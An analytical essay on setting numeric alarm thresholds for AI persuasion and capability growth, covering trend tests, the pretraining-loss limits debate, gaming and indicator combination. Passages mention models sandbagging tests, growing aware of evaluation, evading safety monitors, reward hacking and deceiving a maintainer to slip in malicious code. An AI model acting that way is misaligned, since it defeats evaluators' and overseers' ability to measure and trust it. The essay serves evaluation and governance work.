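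In the example, the score rose by 26 points over five quarters, 11 more than the team expected. The excess is almost two standard errors, so the alarm is probably right, but this isn't certain. To make the test reliable with a limit of 5, the team would need a standard error of about 1 point, which would take 16 times as many participants. Automated tests can be repeated that many times at little cost, so they suit trend alarms better than human trials do, though their results still need regular checks against results from people.

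### Growth of the Epoch index

Researchers already track trends in general AI capability, using data that cover a much longer period than any data on influence. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

Epoch AI also publishes a range for the next record-breaking model's score. For early December 2026, the trend gives about 169, with a 90 per cent interval from 165 to 175. A team could set a trend alarm at the top of that interval, but a model could then be 6 points above the trend, or more than five months ahead of it, without setting off the alarm.

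Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the speed-up was real. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of the data, including a straight line and a curve that shoots up towards infinity, and compared how well each predicted the following six months. It then repeated this as more data came in. This is a tougher test than checking which curve fits best in hindsight, because a flexible curve can follow random bumps that don't help predict later data.

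On three of the four measures, two straight lines fit the results best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several other curves fit nearly as well, so the growth rate remained uncertain. The fourth measure, based on coding tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

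The three measures that sped up mostly concern programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in these fields, which makes it easy to train a model by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. Persuasion is one of those tasks, since checking it properly means talking to people and measuring whether they change their minds. The 14 points a year are therefore a poor estimate of growth in influence. That growth could still speed up, because a developer could train a model specifically to persuade.

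A trend also depends on whose models it includes. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the acceleration of 2024 was an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models then dominated the top of the index. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling of pace, but only in late 2025. If that is right, each company sped up once, perhaps for the same reason, rather than the whole field speeding up twice. An election authority should follow the overall record because it cares about the best model anyone can use. A developer should also follow its own models, because they may be about to speed up as its rivals' models already have.

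### Anthropic's test for acceleration

Anthropic used a trend test in its safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. It built its own version of the Epoch index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It then fitted two straight lines to the scores of its best models, one before a chosen date and one after, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 would mean progress had doubled in speed.

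The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the break. The highest figure comes from the latest break, where the second line connects just two models released two months apart. Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic checked the result by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index as of each past release, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend. It concluded that the trend had bent upwards but did not know whether this would continue.

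Anthropic concluded that the bend was not caused by AI speeding up the company's research. Staff attributed the gains to human research. In a survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power. It added that the slope reflected the work that went into Mythos Preview, so it could not show how much the model would contribute to later ones.

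The cause of faster growth matters less for an influence alarm, because the lead time shrinks whether people or AI systems did the research. Knowing the cause still helps in judging whether the faster pace will last.

Anthropic has since attached a policy threshold to a trend of this kind. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, explains the threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic meets it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. By November 2026, Anthropic had said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thought it already had.

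METR's own investigation shows how hard it is to tell which side of a threshold a trend falls on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was about 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

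Mowshowitz writes that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress stepped up once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Unreleased internal models made that argument hard to maintain. Outsiders may therefore notice a speed-up later than the developer does, and they cannot fully check the developer's account of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

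When a result is close to a threshold, the wording can decide how serious it sounds. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the same report.

A team can avoid this kind of argument by deciding beforehand how to treat an uncertain estimate. Under the rule from Sarlin and von Schweinitz, someone who considers a missed alarm four times as bad as a false one should act when the probability reaches 20 per cent. If the estimate is 1.9, with an interval from 1.3 to 3, there is nearly a 50 per cent chance that the true figure is above 2, so that person would act even though the estimate is still below 2.

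### The fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, before the later stages that turn it into an assistant. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss and argued that developers should use it as a shared measure of progress.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) looked for a change of pace in this record by examining 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT‑3.5, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code. It found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

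A comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers the less dramatic explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve is mostly catching up, and the pace should fall afterwards. The shape of the curve may also be a measurement artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) mentions this suspicion and says that OpenAI admits the set of test data is small, but doubts that this explains the change.

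The sevenfold ratio is so large partly because the earlier pace was so slow. If the invented influence index sped up from 1 point a year to 7, that would also be a sevenfold increase, but the index would still be rising more slowly than the 12 points a year the team has allowed for. This is a reason to base a trend alarm on extra points, as the cumulative-sum test does, rather than on a ratio.

Loss can also stay flat while models improve a great deal. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss hardly changed between GPT‑4 and GPT‑5.2, almost three years apart. Their Epoch scores rose from 126 to 153. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT‑4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

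Influence probably depends heavily on those later stages, in which a model learns how to talk to people and what to refuse. A model could become much more persuasive with no change in its loss, and getting better at predicting OpenAI's code may not make it better at conversation. The advantage of loss is that it is available early. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. An influence team that heard of a sudden fall in loss could book participants for a trial before the model was finished.

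### The missing series for influence

There seems to be no public record of AI persuasion that covers several years with the same method. The large trials used different topics, countries and control groups, so a trend line through their results would reflect changes in method as much as changes in models. A few groups have repeated a test, as Kowal and colleagues did for models' willingness to persuade people on harmful topics, but two rounds can't show whether growth is speeding up.

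The nearest available measure concerns fake images. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that adults in the United States recognised images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71 per cent of the time, but those from models released since 2025 only 54 per cent of the time. This is a real trend in an ability that matters for the information environment. But guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time, so the measure can fall only 4 more percentage points and would miss most further progress. It also measures only whether people recognise the images, not whether the images change what they believe.

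A team can build a series for persuasion now, without waiting years, by testing old models. Hackenburg and colleagues included GPT‑4o, a model from 2024, in experiments that ran into 2026. A team could test nine models released over two years in a single trial, with the same questions and control group. At 1,000 conversations per model, this would take 9,000 conversations, about the number of people in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's study. The trial would give a first growth rate for the safety-buffer formula and an expected gain for the cumulative-sum test.

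The result would be an imperfect history, because testers know more about prompting than they did in 2024 and participants have more experience with chatbots. But these differences would affect all nine models in the same trial, so they should distort the comparison less than joining separate studies would. The work is also urgent, because developers withdraw old models, and testers can no longer add them to the series after that.

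## The case for and against a single numeric trigger

The simplest way to use an alarm level is as a single numeric trigger. People act if a system's score reaches the level and do nothing if it doesn't, whatever else they know about the system. The invented team's local alarm would become such a trigger if the election authority promised to act on every model that scored at least 50.9 and to ignore every model that scored less.

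### What one number offers

A numeric trigger lets outsiders see when a model has crossed it, as they could with Grok 4 and xAI's draft thresholds. An outside group with access to the model can also check the score by repeating the test, but it can't check a trigger that depends on how worried a company's executives are.

A shared numeric trigger also helps rival developers slow down together. Suppose two developers both want to slow down, but each expects to lose customers if it does so alone. General promises to be careful won't help, because neither can tell whether the other is keeping them. If both promise to hold back any model above a certain score, and an auditor they trust does the measuring, each can slow down knowing that the other has to.

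A threshold chosen in advance is also harder to explain away when a company is under pressure to release a system. People with a launch date can nearly always find a respectable reason to discount a worrying result, such as that the test was unrealistic. If the company has published its threshold, it can't just reinterpret the result privately, and releasing the system anyway would mean openly breaking a promise.

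A developer can act without a numeric trigger. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November 2026 because it was concerned about AI speeding up its own development. But if the timing and length of a delay depend on the company's own judgement, rivals have little to match and outsiders can check little.

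### The fire-alarm argument

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why people may fail to act on a danger that each of them can see. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can.) The essay draws on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Of the students who sat alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke. In five of the eight groups of three students, nobody reported it. Of the students who each sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10 per cent reported it.

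Each student looked at the others to see whether this was an emergency, saw that they were calm, and stayed calm too. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door, but it lets people leave without fear of looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky argued that AGI would have no such signal. He expected experts to keep disagreeing about what each advance meant until very late, so people who waited until it was socially acceptable to worry would wait too long.

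The same could happen with influence. An election authority, a platform and a newspaper might all notice cloned voices in the same week, and each might wait for another to call it serious. If all three had agreed on an alarm level beforehand, they could respond together. On this argument, a trigger is useful mainly because people have agreed on it, so even a crude measure could do a lot of good.

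The argument gives less support to a score that one company publishes and nobody else has promised to act on, because such a score is closer to a sign of danger than to an agreed signal to act. The argument also implies that an agreed trigger that misses a danger could leave people slower to act than if they had no trigger, because people who have learned to wait for it may ignore other warning signs.

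### Pachocki's proposed limits

Agreed thresholds became a practical proposal in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested "common limits" for AI developers. The debate that followed is about general capability rather than influence, but it is still a good test of the arguments because two leading developers published their own data and disagreed about what a particular number could be used for.

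The number is pretraining loss. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss on a text is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures: about 0.99 for GPT‑3.5, about 0.91 for GPT‑4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 is the uncertainty of choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.76 is that of choosing among 2.1.

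Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Developers would therefore promise not to cross a first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One candidate is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Later limits would work the same way and be based on loss "and other measurements", so the proposal is not quite a single numeric trigger, although critics have mostly discussed it as a limit on loss.

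Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four difficulties that Pachocki named:

1. Losses are hard to compare between companies.
2. A loss figure has no direct link to test results on which people could act.
3. Loss leaves out progress made outside pretraining.
4. Nobody knows how low loss can go.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that loss per token is hard to compare between companies, partly because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose, with invented figures, that two models predict the same 100 words equally well, each with a total loss of 117. If one company splits the words into 130 tokens, its loss per token is 0.90. If the other splits them into 170, its loss per token is 0.69. A limit triggered by a loss per token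 below 0.70 would stop only the second company, even though both models predict the text equally well.

Dividing by words instead of tokens would solve this, and OpenAI staff quickly replied that such adjustments were not hard. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test data.

The missing link to test results is more serious. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Larsen and colleagues are not very concerned, because this affects only when to apply the limit. They would apply it now, since they think alignment, security and society's preparations are already inadequate. Their answer should satisfy anyone who has already decided to slow down, but it doesn't help people who want to use the number to decide when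 to do so, which is the purpose of an alarm level.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December by publishing Anthropic's own loss record, and concentrated on progress outside pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
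|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT‑4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Much of o3's lead over GPT‑4o comes from reinforcement learning, so the loss figures don't reflect it. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT‑4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher. Likewise, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss implies a minimum level of ability, but a high loss doesn't rule out much greater ability.

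Kaplan also objects that a developer can change its loss figure through how it organises training or formats the test, and that a limit could push developers towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning. Such models may be less safe because they can learn to earn rewards in ways nobody wanted.

Kaplan still wants developers to share their losses, but would add three measures, which Faisal describes. The first is a capability score for the finished model, such as the Epoch index. The second directly tests whether the model can evade safety monitoring, and the third measures how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the figures, because outsiders can't access unreleased models.

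Larsen and colleagues agree that a limit on loss would be incomplete. They suspect that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also worry about overhang, in which developers keep discovering better training methods but the limit stops them from using those methods on a larger scale. If someone then broke or lifted the limit, capability could jump, and anyone who had stolen the methods could use them immediately.

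They still favour the limit, though less than some other ways of slowing down. Overhang makes a delay harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time prevents. That argument is persuasive for a limit on training. For an influence alarm, overhang matters mainly if the response is to hold models back. If an election authority responds by training its staff, for example, no unused progress builds up.

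### Gaming and Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a school judged by exam results may teach pupils little beyond how to pass exams.

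A limit on loss creates an odd version of this problem, because a developer can avoid the limit by making its model look worse. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives a probability of zero to any text containing that letter, so its loss on such a text is infinite and would never fall to the limit. An auditor would easily spot this trick but might miss a subtler one. It may also be unclear whether a new training method counts as gaming.

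In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman writes that it must be easy to raise a model's measured loss while barely harming the abilities people care about. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures would be even easier to game, at least if nobody deliberately sabotages the result on a particular dataset.

A persuasion score is probably one of those easier measures. Short messages and slow replies lowered the AI's result by about 4 points in the debating experiments. They would lower the invented persuasion score by about 24 points and, if nothing else changes, the index by 6. A developer could therefore lower a model's index from 56 to 50, just under the local alarm level, by testing it with a word limit and a delay, and then remove both after release.

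Auditors could prevent most of this gaming by running the test themselves, choosing the topics after the developer has finished the model, and using whatever settings produce the highest score. These safeguards are a better response than abandoning numbers, since a company can choose sympathetic experts as easily as convenient test settings.

### Peaks hidden by an average

A more extreme version of the invented Model B might score 90 on both persuasion and behaviour change but 10 on both cost and personas. Its average would be 50, so it wouldn't set off the local alarm, even though it would be much better than professionals at changing what people think and do.

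The team could catch this model by using the highest component as the index, but no single index suits every harm. The uneven model is more dangerous as a companion than a model that scores 50 on everything, but less dangerous in a campaign whose organisers can't get the missing abilities elsewhere. A single score must rank one model above the other or rank them equally, so it will be wrong about at least one of the two harms, whatever weights the team chooses.

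A separate trigger for each harm would avoid the contradiction. A master score that crosses its threshold whenever any of the separate scores crosses its own would still be several triggers under one name. The objection therefore rules out a single trigger for influence as a whole, but not a single trigger for one harm, such as telephone fraud.

### Abilities that combine

Suppose a developer tests separately for each of the five steps between access to an audience and large-scale harm, and sets a threshold of 85 per cent success on each. In this invented example, an older model succeeds at each step 50 per cent of the time and a newer model 80 per cent. If the steps are independent, the older model completes all five about 3 per cent of the time and the newer one about 33 per cent. The newer model is about ten times as likely to complete the whole task, but it doesn't cross any of the thresholds.

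Abilities from different risk categories can also combine. The model that tried to deceive an open-source maintainer during a cybersecurity challenge was using persuasion to get malicious code accepted. A hacking test with no people in it and a debate about public policy would each cover only part of that attack.

This objection to separate thresholds supports using one number, provided that the number measures the whole task. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a suitable method, the threat simulation assessment. In its biological weapons example, novices simulate the core steps of an attack, some with access to a model and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises the success rate.

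A test of influence could have volunteers run a mock campaign on a closed platform. The result would include interactions between abilities, which an average of component scores leaves out. However, such simulations cover only the combinations that testers think of, and they are expensive enough that a team would probably have to save them for its strongest models.

### Underperformance in tests

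Besides weak elicitation and refusals, a model can score below its real ability because it recognises the test and holds back, which researchers often call sandbagging.

Testers' methods alone can change when a model crosses a threshold. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives two forecasts for benchmarks in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research, one for models with basic tools and prompts and one for models with optimised ones. A trigger based on either forecast would warn at the wrong time if testers and users put different amounts of effort into tools and prompts.

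How much access testers get also matters. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on that model's release, says that outside testers from the UK's AI institute probably received only shallow access. Users with more time and better techniques might later draw out dangerous abilities that the testers could not. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside groups turn its safety filters down or off.

Sandbagging may be the hardest of these problems because it could get worse as models improve. Pachocki expects models with lower losses to become more aware that someone is testing or training them, and the main current methods of checking their alignment to become less reliable. Scores might then be least trustworthy just as models approached the critical level. In the invented example, a model with a true score of 65 that held back by 15 points would score 50 and fail to set off the local alarm, even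 with the 5.1-point margin for measurement error.

Pretraining loss is probably less affected by this, because testers measure it before the model learns to behave as an assistant. For persuasion, testers can train a copy of the model to persuade people and see whether its score jumps. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors use extra training similarly, to recover abilities a company has hidden.

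Even good elicitation can't prove that a model has no hidden abilities. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releases partly by citing upper bounds on the risk from their models. A test score is a lower bound on ability, so a low score is weak support for such a claim. Using several scores instead of one doesn't solve this if the model can hold back on all the tests. Evaluators need better tests, and they can't safely treat a score below the trigger as an all-clear.

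### Reach, defences and permissions

Suppose a shop uses a model with an index score of 60 to answer questions about deliveries. Someone else gives the same model 10,000 social media accounts and permission to post without review. The score is identical, but only the second use could disrupt an election.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) also look beyond the model, though they study a different danger, that people will lose control of AI systems. They think researchers understand too little about how abilities and propensities contribute to that danger, so they concentrate on three other factors. Deployment context is what people use the system for and where. Affordances are the resources and opportunities that let it affect the world, such as those 10,000 accounts. Permissions are what operators authorise the system to do with them. This approach is useful partly because operators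 can limit accounts and permissions now, without first agreeing on how capable the model is.

A defender of a single trigger could reply that the critical level already includes assumptions about reach and defences. In the invented national election, the critical level fell from 80 to 70 when the expected number of attempts doubled, so the team could lower the alarm level whenever the world became more dangerous.

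But the team would need information about the world to know when to do this, so the decision would no longer depend on the score alone. The team would also need different levels for the shop and the posting accounts on the same day. A trigger based only on capability therefore can't determine how people may deploy a model. Capability alone is a better guide before release, when the developer can't know every use and someone might copy the weights, but even then the response has to depend on more than the score.

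### Value judgements behind a decimal

The alarm level is 50.9 because the hypothetical team chose a 90 per cent chance of catching a system exactly at the critical level. A 95 per cent chance would lower the alarm level to 49.4, and a 99 per cent chance would lower it to 46.7. No experiment can determine which level is right, because the answer depends on how bad it would be to miss a dangerous system.

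The choice of critical level has an even larger effect. If it were 75, the experts' next lowest answer, instead of 65, the local alarm level would be 60.9, and neither Model A nor Model B would trigger it. The lower level reflects a decision to protect a small election, and that decision affects the result more than most of the statistical choices do.

Thresholds set in words hide at least as much, though. Google doesn't define "severe" harm, so two readers could both accept the term while one imagines a hundred times as much damage as the other. To set a number, someone has to choose a level, and others can then ask why. The team can make its choices visible by publishing them beside the number. It could also round 50.9 down to 50, since a decimal place is misleading when the standard error is 4 points.

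### Compute thresholds and ageing

Lawmakers have already used a single number to decide which AI models need extra attention: training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It has most of the advantages of a good trigger, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an inspector can check it against the size and running time of a data centre. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European Union's.

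The 10²⁶ threshold was soon outdated. In December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, and that because the rules relied on this threshold alone, they did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

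Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, although it expects this to affect its own models more than most rivals'. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later, and would fall below the lower threshold after about 15 months.

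A law could lower the compute threshold automatically each year, but enforcement would get harder as the threshold fell. backslashN worries about international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Inspectors can watch a few enormous data centres much more easily than everyone with enough chips for a far smaller training run. McCandlish suggests rules should also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

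Capability scores avoid this problem, because an algorithm that makes a model more persuasive should also raise its persuasion score. But they still become outdated as tests become too easy and as the ability needed to cause harm changes, such as when families learn to check suspicious calls or platforms cut their moderation teams.

Regular reviews are the obvious remedy, but their timing is also a guess. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in its index to April 2024, but also cites a METR measure that accelerated by only 40 per cent, in October that year. A sensible rule would give each threshold an expiry date and require an earlier review if a trend alarm goes off. A trigger therefore needs maintenance as it ages, but ageing alone doesn't rule one out.

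### Why the trigger should work in one direction

A single numeric trigger commits its users to act when a score is above the line and to do nothing when it is below. The second commitment is much harder to defend, because a dangerous system can look safe for several reasons. A developer that games the test usually wants a lower score, and a model that deliberately underperforms will get one. An average can hide a dangerous peak, and a system with a modest score may still reach an enormous number of people. These problems do much less to discredit a high score, since a model that scores 70 in a well-run trial has changed what people think and do.

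The election authority could therefore commit only to start preparing when a model scores 50.9 or above. At lower scores, it would be free to respond to other evidence, such as a wave of cloned voices. Rivals could still commit to the same threshold, and people would still have an agreed signal to end the waiting Yudkowsky described.

This arrangement gives developers less certainty, because officials may intervene even when a model is below the threshold. It could also let officials restrict lawful political speech on weak evidence, so they should have to publish their reasons whenever they intervene below the threshold.

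A more general worry is that any agreed line might displace better measures. Larsen and colleagues considered this risk for limits on loss and judged that the benefit of creating a real standard would most likely outweigh it, because developers could add further limits later. That is plausible only if people keep revising the standard, and compute thresholds show how easily a standard can become outdated. A trigger that works in only one direction limits the damage, because nobody can cite an outdated line as permission to ignore a newer danger.

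## Using several indicators and deciding what an alarm sets off

If an election authority can act on other evidence when the index is low, it needs to decide beforehand which evidence counts and how much. Otherwise officials could pick whichever evidence supported what they already wanted to do. The authority also has to decide how to respond to each combination of evidence, because a marginal test score and a wave of cloned voices call for different actions.

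### Three rules for combining indicators

Suppose the invented team has up to three indicators. Each goes off for 80 per cent of dangerous systems and for 10 per cent of the others, called safe here for short. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one indicator doesn't make a mistake by another any more likely. The team considers three rules:

- **Either of two.** A dangerous system escapes only if both indicators miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time, so the rule catches 96 per cent. Both indicators stay quiet about a safe system 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time, so the rule wrongly flags 19 per cent.
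- **Both of two.** The rule catches 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of safe ones.
- **Two of three.** All three indicators go off for 51.2 per cent of dangerous systems and exactly two for another 38.4 per cent, which makes 89.6 per cent. The same sum for safe systems gives 2.8 per cent.

The last column of the table uses the earlier invented figures: 100 evaluations, 5 of them on dangerous systems, with a penalty of 1 for each alarm and 20 for each missed system.

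| Rule (invented example) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 80% | 10% | 33.5 |
| Either of two | 96% | 19% | 26.9 |
| Both of two | 64% | 1% | 40.2 |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 2.8% | 17.5 |

The two-of-three rule is the best one here. It catches about as many dangerous systems as the low alarm level did in the earlier comparison, with less than a third of the false alarms. The either-of-two rule is better only if the loss from a missed system is more than about 49. These totals leave out the cost of running the extra tests, which could be large if each one is a trial with a thousand people.

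### Shared methods and shared errors

The errors of real indicators, like those of the index's components, are rarely independent. Weak elicitation, sandbagging or an unusually receptive group of participants can push the scores of three similar tests in the same direction. If the three indicators always had the same errors, every rule would give the same result as a single indicator.

A milder invented case is more realistic. Shared faults make all three indicators miss the same 10 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly flag the same 5 per cent of safe ones. The remaining errors are independent, and each indicator alone still catches 80 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. The two-of-three rule now catches 86.9 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5.8 per cent of safe ones, twice as many as before. The total loss rises from 17.5 to 22.9,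 barely better than the 24 from the single low alarm level.

Adding a different kind of evidence is therefore more useful than adding another test of the same kind. A persuasion trial, a platform's records of fake accounts and a fraud hotline can all be wrong, but rarely for the same reason. The measures that Kaplan would add to pretraining loss probably also fail in different ways.

### Leading and lagging indicators

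A leading indicator changes before the harm occurs, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. A mixed design for influence could use four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Example | Timing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | The index, or a trial of false personas on a closed platform | Leads, often before release | May not reflect what people do with the model |
| Use and reach | The share of conversations about an election, or the number of accounts running on the model | Leads large-scale harm, but follows release | Heavy use may be harmless, and companies hold the data |
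| Incident reports | Cloned-voice calls, or networks of fake accounts that a platform has removed | Lags the first harm, but may lead the worst of it | Covers only what someone notices and reports |
| Signs of public harm | Money lost to fraud, or voters who stayed at home because of a false message | Lags | Has many other possible causes |

Some evidence from banking suggests that the best indicator depends on how far ahead one wants to look. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, compared six warning signs of banking crises in 26 countries between 1980 and 2012. The best one two to five years ahead was the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far private borrowing, as a share of the economy, is above its long-term trend. Closer to a crisis, the share of income that borrowers spent on repaying debt did better. An election authority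 might similarly rely on tests of AI systems' capabilities a year before a vote, and on data about how the systems are being used in the last few weeks before it.

Drehmann and Tsatsaronis also want a warning sign to be stable, so that it doesn't keep switching on and off, and easy to interpret, because policymakers tend to ignore signals they don't understand. This is a good reason to stop at three or four indicators.

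Mixing leading and lagging indicators creates a problem for the two-of-three rule. Suppose incident reports usually arrive six months after a model crosses the alarm level. If the election authority waited for them before doing anything, the safety-buffer formula would have to allow for another six months of growth. At 12 points a year, this would lower the local alarm level from 50.9 to 44.9 and cause many more false alarms. It makes more sense to take cheap measures when only the index has crossed its alarm level, and save expensive ones for when other evidence confirms the alarm.

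Incident indicators also need to suit the size of the harm. Miguel Serrano and colleagues' index for false claims converts each of its eight indicators to a scale from 0 to 1, averages them and labels any result above 0.75 "alarming". One indicator measures how many languages a claim appears in, and another how many formats, such as text and video. A plain text message in one language scores 0 on both, so its average can't exceed 0.75 even if over a million people see it. That may be reasonable for a European group tracking claims that cross borders. But a message falsely telling one town's voters that polling day has moved could decide a council seat without being labelled "alarming", so a local authority would need a lower threshold.

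### Matching the response to the evidence

An alarm can set off four increasingly expensive responses. The developer can test the model again, with better prompts and more participants. Outside reviewers can examine the results. The developer can tighten access, for example by limiting how many accounts one customer may run. Finally, the developer can delay a release.

The cost-loss rule applies to each response step separately. A step is worth taking when the probability that the system is dangerous exceeds the step's extra cost divided by the extra loss it prevents. The invented figures below divide the loss of 20 from a missed system among the four steps.

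| Response (invented example) | Extra cost | Extra loss prevented | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| More testing | 0.05 | 5 | 1% |
| Outside review | 0.4 | 4 | 10% |
| Tighter access | 2 | 6 | 33% |
| Delayed release | 4 | 5 | 80% |

The number of indicators that go off can be used to estimate roughly how likely a system is to be dangerous. Before any test, the odds that it is dangerous are 5 to 95. Each indicator goes off for 80 per cent of dangerous systems and 10 per cent of safe ones, so one that goes off multiplies the odds by 8. One that does not go off multiplies them by 20/90, or about 0.22. If the indicators' errors are independent, the probability that the system is dangerous is about 2 per cent when one of three indicators goes off, 43 per cent when two do and 96 per cent when all three do. One indicator therefore justifies more testing, two justify an outside review and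 tighter access, and three justify a delay.

Shared faults make these probabilities much less reliable. With the faults described above, the probability after all three indicators go off is only 40 per cent, which isn't enough for a delay. If only two go off, the probability is higher, at 63 per cent, because a shared fault would have set off the third as well. The outside reviewers should therefore start by looking for a common cause, such as one company recruiting the participants for every test. If they find none, the case for a delay is much stronger.

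The figures also assume that a developer can tighten access later. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't do this, because anyone may already have a copy. Delaying such a release prevents much more of the loss, so weaker evidence should be enough to justify a delay.

### Bank buffers: a guide for judgement

Bank regulators have used a graded response of this kind since the 2008 financial crisis. The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that banks must build up when lending grows dangerously fast. In a downturn, regulators release it so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

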